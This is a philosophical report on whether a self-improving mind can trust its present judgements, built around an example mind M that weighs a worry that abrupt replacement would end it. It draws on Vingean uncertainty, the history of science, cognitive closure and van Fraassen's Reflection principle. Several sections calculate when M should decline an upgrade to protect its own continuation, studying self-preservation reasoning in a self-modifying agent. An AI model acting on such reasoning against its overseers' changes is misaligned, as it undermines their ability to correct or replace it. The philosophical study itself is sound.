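# Can a Self-Improving Mind Trust Its Present Judgements After It Becomes Far More Intelligent?

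## The question and the distinctions it needs

A mind that can alter its own workings may become able to make itself far more intelligent. It has to decide whether and how to do so using its present judgement, which the resulting mind may think poor. People face a mild form of this problem when they choose an education or a religious life, knowing that the choice will change how they later assess it. The problem grows with the size of the change, because the earlier mind may be unable to follow the later mind's reasons. Epistemologists study when people should trust their future opinions, and decision theorists study choice among options with uncertain results. Philosophers of personal identity ask what it takes to survive a change. A smaller body of work, mostly by AI researchers, concerns agents that rewrite themselves or build their successors.

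In this report, an upgrade is any change that makes a mind much more intelligent. The earlier self is the mind before the upgrade, and the later self is the mind after it. These terms leave open whether the two are the same individual, because that is disputed. A judgement is valid if it is correct, whether or not the later self still holds it.

Suppose a mind, M, has three options. It can stay as it is, improve in small steps that it can undo, or let a far more intelligent version replace it in one step. M has thought about the last option and arrived at the claim, C, that abrupt replacement would end it. C is a continuity concern, a judgement that a change would end the mind rather than merely improve it. M's credence in C, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), is 0.9.

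### Three questions about C

M can ask whether its later self will still hold C, whether that self will approve of M's having acted on C, and whether C is valid. These questions are easy to confuse. For example, "One day I will laugh at this fear" is a prediction about an opinion, but it can sound like a reason to drop the fear. The fear may be correct no matter how many people come to laugh at it.

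Suppose M acts on C, declines the replacement, and improves itself in small steps instead. After a great many steps, its later self no longer holds C. It now thinks that a mind survives if its memories and projects continue, and that the replacement would have preserved M's. It still approves of M's caution, because M had a credence of 0.9 that the replacement would end it, the slower path had few drawbacks, and nobody should fault a decision for not using information the decider lacked. Yet C may still be correct. The later self may reason superbly about most things and badly about this one, or one of the small steps may have made it careless about survival.

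All the answers can also be reversed. Suppose the later self still holds C but condemns M for acting on it, because a quick upgrade would have averted some disaster that it thinks mattered more than M's survival. Suppose also that C is false, so both selves are mistaken in holding it.

M also has more than one possible later self. The mind produced by the small steps and the one produced by the abrupt replacement may disagree about C, so the question "What will I think later?" has no single answer until M chooses a path.

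### How a later self can differ

M might disagree with its later self for several different reasons. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes two imaginary characters who help to separate these reasons. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, he sees at once what follows from each, and he never has to think about his own brain. He learns by watching the screen and ruling out the games that do not fit. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it, and she is made of parts she can alter. Alexei's later self differs from him only in having seen more. M is like Emmy, and its later self can differ from it in four ways.

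The later self may have more evidence. For example, it may have read the records of other minds that were abruptly replaced. This is the easiest case to handle, because M can list the findings the records might contain and decide today how much each should change its credence in C.

It may instead have no new evidence but have thought for longer about the old evidence. Suppose M has complete descriptions of itself and of the replacement procedure. These determine whether the procedure preserves the links among M's memories, but M lacks the computing power to work out the answer. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already sees every consequence of what it knows. Demski and Garrabrant list "logical uncertainty", the problem of combining logic with probability, as an open problem. M can still assign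 a probability to the answer. But it cannot treat arguments as it treated the records, by writing out each possible argument in advance and deciding what it would be worth, because writing out and checking an argument is the thinking that M has yet to do.

A stranger problem is that the later self may understand minds and their changes through concepts that M lacks. The words "end" and "me" in C may not fit those concepts, and C could turn out to be badly put, neither true nor false as it stands. Similarly, a chemist of 1750 who asked how much phlogiston a metal had lost on heating would get no figure from a modern chemist, only a different account of what happens to heated metals. Demski and Garrabrant use "ontological crisis" for the discovery that one's model of the world, or even one's goal, was framed in terms that do not match reality. Epistemologists speak of "awareness growth" when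 someone comes to consider possibilities or concepts that they could not previously entertain. Until that happens, M cannot divide its credence among the new hypotheses, because it cannot state them.

Finally, the later self may have different values. It may agree with M about every fact, including the validity of C, and still not mind. Such a change need not come from any discovery, so M gains nothing by searching for something it has overlooked. M has to decide whose standards to use when it chooses. Demski and Garrabrant raise the worry that Emmy might modify her original goals in undesirable ways. "Undesirable" has to mean undesirable by those original goals, and an Emmy whose goals had changed might see nothing wrong.

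Most upgrades would probably mix these differences, and knowing the mix doesn't settle whether an upgrade was good. An upgrade is sound if it changes opinions only through better thinking or evidence, and corrupting if it changes them in some other way, such as by deleting M's dread of ending because the dread was slowing down its planning. Either kind could lead the later self to reject C, so the rejection alone doesn't show which kind took place.

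### Judgements of unequal security

M has many opinions besides C, and it should not expect them all to last equally well. For example, it thinks that 7 × 8 = 56, that the replacement procedure takes four hours, and that its survival matters more than speed.

The arithmetic looks safest because its truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "All bachelors are unmarried", which is necessary in this sense, with "It rains in Paris", which could have been false even if it is true. If a later self denied that 7 × 8 = 56, M would have good grounds for suspecting the upgrade. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) points out that a belief in a necessary truth can still be badly held, because someone can reach it by a guess or by wishful thinking. M may also make a mistake in a long calculation.

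Descartes had a deeper worry, that his own mind might be built in a way that makes it err even about the simplest things. On the encyclopedia's reading, he held that a person cannot doubt a simple truth while attending to it, but that the doubt returns once attention moves elsewhere. Being certain at a moment is therefore different from being certain over time. An upgrade makes this doubt practical for M, which can be sure of its sums today and still wonder whether the rebuilt mind will judge sums reliably.

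M's belief about the four hours rests on observation, so a later self with better instruments may correct it. A later self might also abandon M's ranking of survival above speed, but it could do so without having found a mistake. Philosophers have no agreed test for showing that such a ranking is wrong, and they dispute whether there is any fact for it to be wrong about.

C draws on more than one of these kinds. Suppose M has credence 0.95 that the replacement would completely interrupt its running, and credence 0.95 that M would not survive such an interruption. It sees no other way the replacement could end it, so it multiplies the two and gets 0.9025, or about 0.9. Engineers could raise or lower the first figure by inspecting the procedure, but no inspection would settle the second, because M could know every physical detail of the interruption and still be unsure whether it would survive,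 and theories of personal identity disagree about the answer. Descartes's "I exist" offers little help, because M can be certain of it whenever it thinks it, but it covers only the moment of thinking and implies nothing about whether M will exist tomorrow.

### Certainty and confidence enough to act

A credence of 0.9 falls short of certainty, and whether that matters depends on what certainty is and what M wants it for. In *Certainty*, an overview of recent work, the philosopher Andrew Moon distinguishes psychological certainty, an extremely high degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, a high degree of justification. His example is Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. An upgrade could similarly leave the later self wholly sure that C is false without giving it better grounds than M has.

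Descartes also recognised moral certainty, which he described as "sufficient to regulate our behaviour" even though the belief may be false (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Some philosophers think that action demands more than this. Bob Beddor argues that we may rely on a premise in practical reasoning only if we are certain of it, and that otherwise we should rely on the premise that it is likely. The encyclopedia objects that we may also be uncertain whether it is likely, so the retreat may never end. It adds that people sensibly rely on slightly uncertain premises all the time, as when someone walks home assuming that one path is as good as another.

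Beddor's position is milder than it sounds, because he thinks the standard for "certain" shifts with context. Moon reports his comparison with "straight": a microscopic dent stops a satellite's antenna from counting as straight, but not a television's. M's options similarly call for different standards, because M can undo a small step if it turns out to be wrong, but if it wrongly dismisses C, no M will remain to correct the mistake.

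M therefore needs a way to act on a credence as it stands. To have a credence of 0.9 in C is to treat C as being as likely as drawing a white ball from an urn in which nine balls out of ten are white. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by one's credence that it will come about. Suppose M gives the value 0 to its own ending, 10 to staying as it is, and 50 to a replacement that it survives. The expected value of abrupt replacement is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is less than 10, so M should stay as it is. If M valued a survived replacement at 200, the expected value would be 20, and replacement would be better than staying even though M still thought that it would probably end. The two options have equal expected value when M values a survived replacement at 100, ten times the value of staying.

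So the figure of 0.9 does not by itself settle what M should do. The small steps need a separate calculation, using a credence that the series would gradually end M and a value for the outcome. All the values in these calculations are also M's present values. Even by those values, assigning 0 to M's ending is questionable, because a very intelligent mind would still exist and M may care a good deal about what it does.

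### Expecting good play without foreseeing the moves

All this assumes that M can form some expectation about a mind far cleverer than itself, and people have long suspected that it cannot. The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on the theory of advanced AI, quotes the letter. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to argue that Vinge's lesson is only partly right.

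Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move. Its programmers did not play at that level, so they could not predict its moves. But they knew it chose moves for their tendency to win. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict what a more intelligent agent will do or conclude, while still having grounded expectations about how well it will do.

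Arbital illustrates how odd the combination is with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. At each turn an onlooker assigns a probability to every legal move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but the forecast of how the game will go is different. When Deep Blue makes a move that the onlooker thought unlikely, the onlooker should conclude that the move is probably better than it looks and that Deep Blue's opponent is in more trouble than before. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder. The onlooker therefore knows something about how Deep Blue selects moves, in addition to the probabilities for its next move.

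A reader of Arbital's companion entry *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could in theory predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. The entry allows for this by restricting its claim to prediction without the aid of a machine, and the reader conceded that the paperwork would take too long to be feasible. M has a further problem, because computing its later self's reasoning line by line would come close to running that later self, which is what M is trying to decide about.

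Deep Blue's programmers had ordinary reasons to expect it to play well. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky attributes their confidence to their understanding of how the machine searched through possible continuations. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of the builders, recalled that the team had roughly doubled the machine's speed since its defeat in 1996, added chess knowledge to its chips, and had grandmasters play against it to find its weaknesses. He was confident that the new version was much better than the old, but he thought a drawn match was the most likely result and still expected a draw going into the last game. Arbital's claim that one grows surer of the outcome as one grows less sure of the moves fits a game between Deep Blue and an amateur, but against Kasparov the builders had much less reason to expect a win than to expect strong play.

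An episode from the first game shows how the reasoning can go wrong. *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, in The Conversation, reports one designer's account that a glitch stopped the program from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random one. Kasparov, the best player in the world, took the move for deep strategy. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, cites Nate Silver's argument that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, though nobody can say how far it affected his later play. Kasparov had mistaken something like RandomBlue for Deep Blue, and M could make the same mistake about a startling verdict on C.

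Ordinary thinking and planning also require this kind of trust. Yudkowsky observes that a chess player who decides to think for another minute cannot know in advance what it will think, and would not bother if it expected those thoughts to be aimed at losing. Demski and Garrabrant mention a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and leaves the individual steps to a future self. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced work in which logicians have tried to base such trust on proof.

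M's position is worse than that of Deep Blue's builders in two respects. First, the builders chose the program's goal, whereas M may not know what its later self will want. Arbital notes that one can be surer of an intelligent agent's methods than of its goals. For example, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that it moved power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. M can likewise be fairly confident that its later self will secure its energy supply and check its calculations, but much less confident that it will care whether M survived. Second, the builders could count the program's wins and losses. M could also test an improved version of itself on chess, engineering or mathematical proof, but nobody keeps such a score for claims like C, so a later self with an excellent record elsewhere would still have none on the question of M's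 survival.

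## Whether there could be reasons a mind cannot yet understand

M can expect its later self to reason well without knowing what it will conclude. That invites a sceptical argument about C, and about everything else M believes:

1. Large gains in understanding have overturned judgements that people held with confidence.
2. Those people often had no way of finding the reasons beforehand.
3. The upgrade would be a larger gain than any of these.
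4. So M cannot be certain that any given judgement of its own will stand.

The conclusion is weaker than it may look, because M may expect most of its judgements to stand without knowing for certain which ones will. A judgement also stands merely if the later self still holds it, so the argument has no bearing on validity unless the later self tends to be right when it changes its mind.

### The record of science

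The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces disputes about the first premise to the 1890s, when Tolstoy predicted that later generations would regard some of the science of his day much as his own generation regarded medieval scholasticism. The best-known modern version comes from Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), which attacks the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is roughly true. Laudan listed theories that had worked well before scientists rejected them, such as the caloric theory, on which heat is a fluid, and the theory of the optical aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. Fresnel's version of the aether theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, and experiment confirmed it. Laudan estimated that for every highly successful past theory whose central terms still seem to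 refer to something real, there were half a dozen successful theories whose terms do not.

The pessimistic induction concludes from this kind of record that today's successful theories are probably false as well, but it is a poor way to estimate a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics point out that Laudan did not choose his examples at random and that they all predate the twentieth century. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124 and found that 72% were accepted and 15% abandoned, with the rest under debate. But a pessimist will say that many of the accepted theories just haven't failed yet. Ludwig Fahrbach argues that the abandoned theories come from the first 5% of all scientific work, because science has grown so quickly. Brad Wray replies that someone could have used the same argument in 1890 or 1950, and would have been wrong.

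Peter Lewis's objection is more useful to M. Suppose that one theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false theories succeed too. Out of 1,000 theories, all 20 true ones are successful, and so are 49 of the 980 false ones. Only 20 of the 69 successful theories are true, or 29%. Success is still a good test, because it raises a theory's chance of being true from 2% to 29%. A long list of successful but false theories may therefore show that true theories were rare, rather than that scientists judged badly. M cannot apply the record to C, because it doesn't know how many rival accounts of survival there are or how well its own way of judging screens out the false ones.

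The second premise has better support. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternative theories that the evidence of the time supported about as well as their own. Votsis, reviewing the book, calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. A physicist in 1800 could not have weighed Newton's gravitational force against the curvature of spacetime, because nobody had yet proposed that spacetime was curved. According to a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Stanford thinks that human faculties are poorly suited to thinking of all the serious possibilities. If so, a mind can review every explanation it has thought of, reject all but one for good reasons, and still be wrong. M's case for C may have this structure, since M rejected every account it could think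 of on which it would survive the replacement.

### What survived of Newton

A common reply is that successful theories survive as approximations, and the usual example is Newtonian mechanics. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly with each orbit. Under Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for 531 arc-seconds of this shift per century, about 43 fewer than astronomers observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Einstein accepted the figure of 531. He required his own theory to yield Newton's law of attraction as a limiting case, and used the curvature of spacetime to explain the rest of the shift.

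Momentum gives a simpler illustration. In Newton's mechanics, a body with mass m and speed v has momentum mv. In special relativity, its momentum is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. The Earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, which is a ten-thousandth of c, so v²/c² is about one hundred-millionth and the two formulas differ by about five parts in a billion. A physicist in 1800 would have been wrong to think Newton's formula was exact, but right to claim only that it was accurate to one part in a million for planets, because planets move much more slowly than light.

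Laudan objects that this covers only part of what the older physicists believed. One theory is a limiting case of another only if the later theory gives nearly the same values to everything the earlier one described. Nineteenth-century physicists made claims about the density and fine structure of the aether, and relativity gives these no values because it has no aether. The formulas physicists had checked against measurement lasted better than their beliefs about what the world contains.

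M can therefore protect many of its judgements by weakening them. For example, "The procedure takes about four hours" will probably survive almost any upgrade. M could also weaken C to the claim that the replacement would interrupt its running and produce a cleverer mind with its memories. The later self would probably agree, but the weakened claim leaves out what M was worried about. C is about what M is, so it is more like the beliefs about the aether than like the formula for momentum. Unlike the aether theory, C also has no successful predictions to support it.

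### The child and the adult

The people in these examples had new instruments, new mathematics and better colleagues, but their brains had not changed. The third premise needs a case in which the mind itself improves, and the clearest one is growing up. A child of four who watches someone pour juice from a wide glass into a narrow one will often insist that there is now more juice. Explaining the mistake does little good at that age, and the child has no sign that they are missing anything. A few years later, the same child finds the mistake obvious.

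The comparison does show that a mind can be confident, mistaken and unable to follow the correction. But a child has far better grounds for trusting adults than M has for trusting its later self. The adults around the child were once children themselves, and they mostly agree with one another about the juice. The child can also test them by asking them to find a lost toy or predict when the rain will stop. M, by contrast, may be the first mind of its kind to consider the upgrade. Growing up is also an evolved process that a great many children have gone through, whereas an upgrade is a new design and may go wrong in new ways.

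Unlike a four-year-old, M can also write an argument down, check each step, look for counterexamples and ask how often it has been wrong about similar questions. Perhaps gaining these abilities is the only step of its kind, and all later improvement consists of doing the same things faster and better. Or there may be further steps, of which M has as little idea as the child has of proof. Comparing M with the child doesn't show which is true.

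Even a child is right about many things. It knows its name, who its mother is, and that falling off a wall hurts. Adults also drop some childhood opinions without refuting them. A man who thought at six that nothing was more important than his rabbit may no longer care about rabbits, even though he never discovered that he was wrong.

### Unthought of, too long, or closed

A reason could be unavailable to M because nobody has thought of it yet. In 1800, for example, nobody had thought of curved spacetime, but once Einstein had worked the idea out, other physicists could learn it with effort. If the later self rejects C for a reason like this, it could explain the reason to M, and M might be persuaded immediately.

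Other reasons may be too long for M to read, even if it could understand every step. If M checks one step per second, an argument with a trillion steps will take it more than 31,000 years. People deal with smaller versions of this problem by sharing the work and using machines. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community does. M could likewise rely on a proof-checking program for an argument it cannot read, if someone can state the argument in a form the program accepts.

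A third possibility is that M's kind of mind could never understand the reason, however long it had. McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. Atoms would still exist, but this mind could never think of them, so it could never explain the things that atoms explain, although it might notice that those things needed explaining. McGinn believes that humans are in this position about how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows people their conscious states but not how those states depend on the brain, and he thinks that studying the brain from outside will not supply the missing concept either.

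Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), defends the possibility that reality has features some minds could never conceive. He imagines a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine and nobody can understand general relativity. If one of them suggested that reality had features none of them could ever conceive, the suggestion would be true, and Nagel sees no reason to think that adult humans are different. According to Boudry and colleagues, Jerry Fodor argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent. If he is right, there will be things that even the later self cannot represent.

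The case for any particular closure is much weaker. McGinn concedes that a long record of failing to solve a problem is "scarcely conclusive", and he relies heavily on how baffling the problem feels. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that people can have a true theory without being able to make intuitive sense of it. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of particles very accurately, though many say they cannot picture what it describes. Bafflement is therefore evidence only that a theory would be hard to grasp. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, adds that McGinn's claim that consciousness has a natural explanation conflicts with his reasons for thinking humans cannot find one.

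This distinction gives M an option that the sceptical argument tends to obscure: it could accept a theory without grasping it, as physicists do. M might one day have a theory of minds on which C is false and see that the theory's other predictions are excellent, but still find it unbelievable that M could survive the replacement. It could then accept the theory anyway. But the theory's successes would presumably concern memory and behaviour, and M would have to decide whether they gave it any reason to trust the theory about survival.

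Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, offers a more ambitious argument against closure. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) explains that he associates a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another, so that two schemes differ only where translation fails. He then argues that neither complete nor partial failure makes sense. Complete failure would require a largely true language that nobody could translate into ours, and Davidson thinks we don't understand what "true" means for sentences we cannot translate. In the case of partial failure, we have to assume that speakers are right about most things by our own standards in order to translate them at all, and once we have assumed that much agreement, we can treat the remaining differences as ordinary differences of opinion.

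If Davidson is right about the need for agreement, M could not recognise the later self as having beliefs if it rejected nearly everything M believes. But translation may work better in one direction than in the other. A nine-year-old can restate only part of what adults say, though adults can usually restate what the nine-year-old says. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could also use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that no truths were beyond their understanding. The argument counts against a wholesale reversal of M's opinions, but it allows additions that M cannot follow, and one addition might be enough to overturn C.

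The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that humans are already "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. Part of his case is that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation that another computer can. If thinking is computation, then a cleverer mind differs from a human one only in speed and memory, and humans can add to both. But carrying out every step of an argument may not amount to understanding it. Even if it does, Deutsch has shown only that the reasons McGinn would call closed are very long rather than impossible to understand. M has to choose before it could get through them, so the difference matters little to its choice. The sceptical argument would therefore lose little if closure turned out to be impossible.

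### Whether the argument undermines itself

To conclude that C is probably false because its later self will reject it, M must believe that its later self will judge better. That belief is one of M's present judgements. If M cannot be certain of any of them, it cannot be certain of this one, and a critic might conclude that the argument undermines itself. Ludwig Boltzmann made a similar complaint in 1901. Some physicists of his day distrusted hypotheses about atoms because scientists had discarded so many hypotheses in the past, and they trusted only equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boltzmann replied that if this history counted against hypotheses, it counted against the equations too.

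The objection works against extreme scepticism. Suppose M adopts the rule that each of its judgements is more likely to be false than true. The rule is also one of M's judgements, so by its own standard it is probably false, and M has no reason to follow it. But the conclusion above was only that M should not be certain. M should not be certain of that conclusion either, but can still give it a credence of 0.95.

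M also cannot recover its certainty by doubting the premises. Suppose it gives them a credence of 0.8 and thinks that, if they are true, the later self has a 0.3 probability of rejecting C. M must then give that rejection a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. This figure would fall to zero only if M were certain that the premises were false, or certain that the later self would not reject C even if they were true. The objection gives M no grounds for either certainty.

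The objection does limit how far the doubt can spread. M needs memory, some history and some arithmetic to state the argument, so it cannot use the argument to reject them. M also has better grounds for trusting its later self on engineering than on survival, because it can test only the engineering judgements. So although its later self might well reject a judgement like C, that would be weaker evidence of a mistake than the rejection of an engineering judgement. If M comes to doubt that its later self will judge survival well, it has a reason to be wary of the upgrade, but C is no more probable than before.

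### What unknown reasons do to a credence

Suppose M has a credence of 0.9 in C and accepts that there may be reasons bearing on C that it cannot now understand. M has to decide whether to change its credence.

The mind might think that the unknown reasons cancel out, since for every possible reason against C there may be one in favour. James Lenman discussed a similar question about the remote effects of actions in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. Lenman argued that our ignorance of such effects does not entitle us to treat them as cancelling out. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argued that it does when the ignorance is symmetrical. For example, helping a stranger across the road might lead to a disaster centuries later, but so might refusing to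 help, and you have no reason to think one more likely than the other.

The bare possibility of unknown reasons gives M no cause to change its credence in C. If good reasons tend to favour the truth, and M thinks C is probably true, it should expect a new reason to favour C more often than not. Suppose M's odds on C are nine to one, and it expects to learn one new reason strong enough to multiply or divide those odds by nine. A favourable reason would raise M's credence from 0.9 to about 0.99, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.5. If such a reason points towards the truth nine times out of ten, the probability that it favours C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and M's average later credence is exactly 0.9. If M mistakenly treated the two outcomes as equally likely, the average would be about 0.74, and the mere prospect of learning something would seem to count against C.

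A general rule of moving credences towards 0.5 to allow for unknown reasons gives inconsistent results. The argument for such a rule is that a mind that is missing so much shouldn't be so confident. But the rule doesn't specify which credences to adjust. M's credence in C is the product of two credences of 0.95, one that the replacement would interrupt M's running and one that M would not survive the interruption. If M moves its credence in C halfway to 0.5, it gets about 0.7. If it moves each of the two components halfway to 0.5 and then multiplies them, it gets about 0.53.

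This view is partly right, though. If M finds that only 70% of the philosophical claims to which it once gave a credence of 0.95 have held up, it has learned that it is overconfident about such claims. It should then lower the second component to about 0.7 but leave the first at 0.95, because engineers can check the first. Its credence in C becomes 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. M's record justifies this correction, which the mere possibility of unknown reasons would not.

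The remaining answer is that M's credence should become imprecise, a range of values with none that M prefers. Greaves thinks this may be the right response when our ignorance is not symmetrical, meaning that we have particular reasons to expect effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. M may be in that position. People often lose their fear of a change once they have been through it, which suggests that C may look foolish later. But a mind that exists only because of the replacement might be too ready to think well of it, which suggests that some of the later arguments against C will be bad. M may be unable to say how much weight to give either consideration.

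If M's credence in C is imprecise, its credences and values may not determine what it should do. Suppose its credence ranges from 0.6 to 0.95. With the values used earlier, 0 for M's ending, 10 for staying as it is and 50 for a replacement that it survives, the expected value of abrupt replacement is 20 at a credence of 0.6 and 2.5 at 0.95. Replacement is therefore better than staying at one end of the range and worse at the other. M should not adopt a range just because it can imagine unknown reasons, since those alone left its credence at 0.9. It needs specific evidence on both sides that it has tried and failed to weigh.

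## Whether to defer now to what the later self is expected to believe

M may be able to forecast what its later self will think of C, which would give it more to go on than the possibility of unknown reasons. For example, it may have watched other minds improve themselves in small steps and seen most of them give up claims like C. If M expects to give up C too, it has to decide whether to give it up now.

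In everyday life, it often makes sense to defer now to what you expect to believe later. A traveller who is sure that tomorrow's traffic report will convince her that the bridge is closed should plan another route today. But a man who expects to drink a lot tonight and then feel sure that he can drive home safely should not conclude now that he will be able to. M needs to know whether its upgrade is more like reading the traffic report or more like drinking.

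### Reflection

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection. Write P0 for someone's present credences and Pt for their credences at a later time t. For any claim A and any number r, Reflection requires that

P0(A | Pt(A) = r) = r.

The upright bar means "on the supposition that". On the supposition that your credence in rain on Sunday will be 0.7 by Friday, your credence in rain should already be 0.7. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) mentions a forerunner without numbers that Binkley proposed in 1968: if you now believe that you will believe something tomorrow, you should believe it today.

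People seldom know exactly what credence they will have, but they can multiply each possible later credence by its probability and add up the results. If they obey Reflection, the sum equals their present credence:

P0(A) = Σ r × P0(Pt(A) = r).

In other words, one's present credence should equal the average of the credences one expects to have later. M met this condition in the last section, where it expected to learn one new reason but its average later credence stayed at 0.9. So M can expect to change its mind, as long as the expected rises and falls in its credence balance out.

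Suppose M forecasts what its later self would think of C after taking the small steps. It gives a 0.8 probability that this self will find C absurd and give it a credence of 0.05, and a 0.2 probability that it will give C a credence of 0.95. The expected credence is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. M's present credence is 0.9, so under Reflection it cannot keep both that credence and the forecast.

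### The bets and the weather forecaster

Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with a diachronic Dutch book. This is a series of bets, made at different times, that guarantees the bettor a loss even though each bet seems fair to them when they make it. Suppose that a referee will eventually reveal whether C is true, and that M will buy or sell any bet at a price it considers fair. In a simplified version of the argument, a bookmaker offers M three transactions:

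1. Today, M pays $90 for a ticket that will pay $100 if C is true. With a credence of 0.9, M considers this a fair price.
2. Also today, M bets on its own later opinion. It will receive $18 if its later credence in C is 0.05 and pay $72 if it is 0.95. M thinks the lower figure is four times as likely, so this seems fair too.
3. After the upgrade, M sells the ticket back at the price it then considers fair, which will be $5 or $95.

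If M's later credence is 0.05, it loses $85 on the ticket and wins $18 on the other bet. If its later credence is 0.95, it makes $5 on the ticket and loses $72 on the other bet. Either way it loses $67, whether or not C is true. The bookmaker needs to know only M's credences and doesn't need an opinion about C. If M's present credence had been 0.23, it would have paid $23 for the ticket and broken even.

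One might reply that M would see the loss coming and refuse to go on. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) considers a boy, Pierino, who values a block at three marbles but knows that in a year he will value a marble at three blocks. He trades three marbles for one block, and a year later he gives nine blocks to get them back. Van Fraassen argues that if Pierino would refuse the second trade, then he will not value marbles as the story supposes. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher thought that a sensible agent would avoid the first bet instead.

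By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest his case on bets, because they depend on a theory of decision that may be too simple. He replaced them with a weather forecaster who says on the evening news that the chance of rain is 50%, then updates the figure overnight. The forecaster's own manual shows that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in. The evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one, so 50% is too high, and this is clear without any betting. Van Fraassen concluded that a person's present opinion should lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have.

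M could point out that 0.9 lies between 0.05 and 0.95. But van Fraassen applies the rule to estimates of any quantity, and this brings back the stricter requirement about averages. If someone buys the $100 ticket after the upgrade at the price M's later self considers fair, the later self will estimate the buyer's profit at zero, whatever its credence in C. Zero is therefore the only estimate in the range, so the rule requires M to estimate the profit at zero now. Yet M thinks the ticket is worth $90 and expects its later self to price it at $23 on average, so it estimates the profit at $67.

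This derivation assumes that M and its later self have precise credences. Van Fraassen discusses a man who has just read a convincing article and has a credence of 0.98 that croissants have health benefits, but who knows that he often changes his mind about such things. The man may satisfy the principle if he expects to end up with a vague opinion that doesn't exclude his present one. M could satisfy it in the same way if it expected its later self to be undecided about C, but it expects that self to find C absurd.

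### The price of keeping 0.9

M has three ways to make its opinions consistent. It can lower its credence in C to 0.23, revise its forecast, or suppose that its later self may reject C for some reason other than better thinking or evidence. The third option will appeal to a mind attached to C, but it requires M to doubt that the upgrade will reliably improve its judgement.

Suppose that whether the upgrade is sound is independent of whether C is true, and that a corrupted later self would always have a credence of 0.05 in C. A sound later self would then have an average credence of 0.9, the same as M's now. If q is the probability that the upgrade is corrupting, the average later credence is (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 0.05. Setting this equal to the 0.23 in M's forecast gives q = 0.67/0.85, or about 0.79. M can therefore keep its credence of 0.9 only if it thinks the small steps have a nearly 80%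 chance of corrupting it.

Changing the assumptions doesn't help much. If some corrupted selves believed C firmly, M would need an even higher probability of corruption to explain the low average it expects. If M dropped the independence assumption and was certain that C was true whenever the upgrade corrupted M, the figure would fall only to 0.67/0.95, or about 0.71.

If M is less suspicious of the upgrade, its credence in C should be much lower. Suppose M keeps its forecast and the original assumptions but puts the probability of corruption at 0.5. A sound later self would then have to average 0.41 for the overall average to be 0.23. M's own credence should therefore be 0.41, so M should think C is probably false despite the even chance of corruption.

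If M expects a sound later self to find C absurd, M cannot coherently remain confident in C. Expecting to laugh at a fear one day is not by itself a reason to drop it, but it becomes one if M expects to laugh because it has understood something.

M might do better to revise the forecast. Any good reasons it has for C are also reasons to expect a sound later self to agree, and M may have arrived at 0.8 merely by imagining how foolish its present views could look one day. A forecast based on the histories of other minds would be harder to dismiss.

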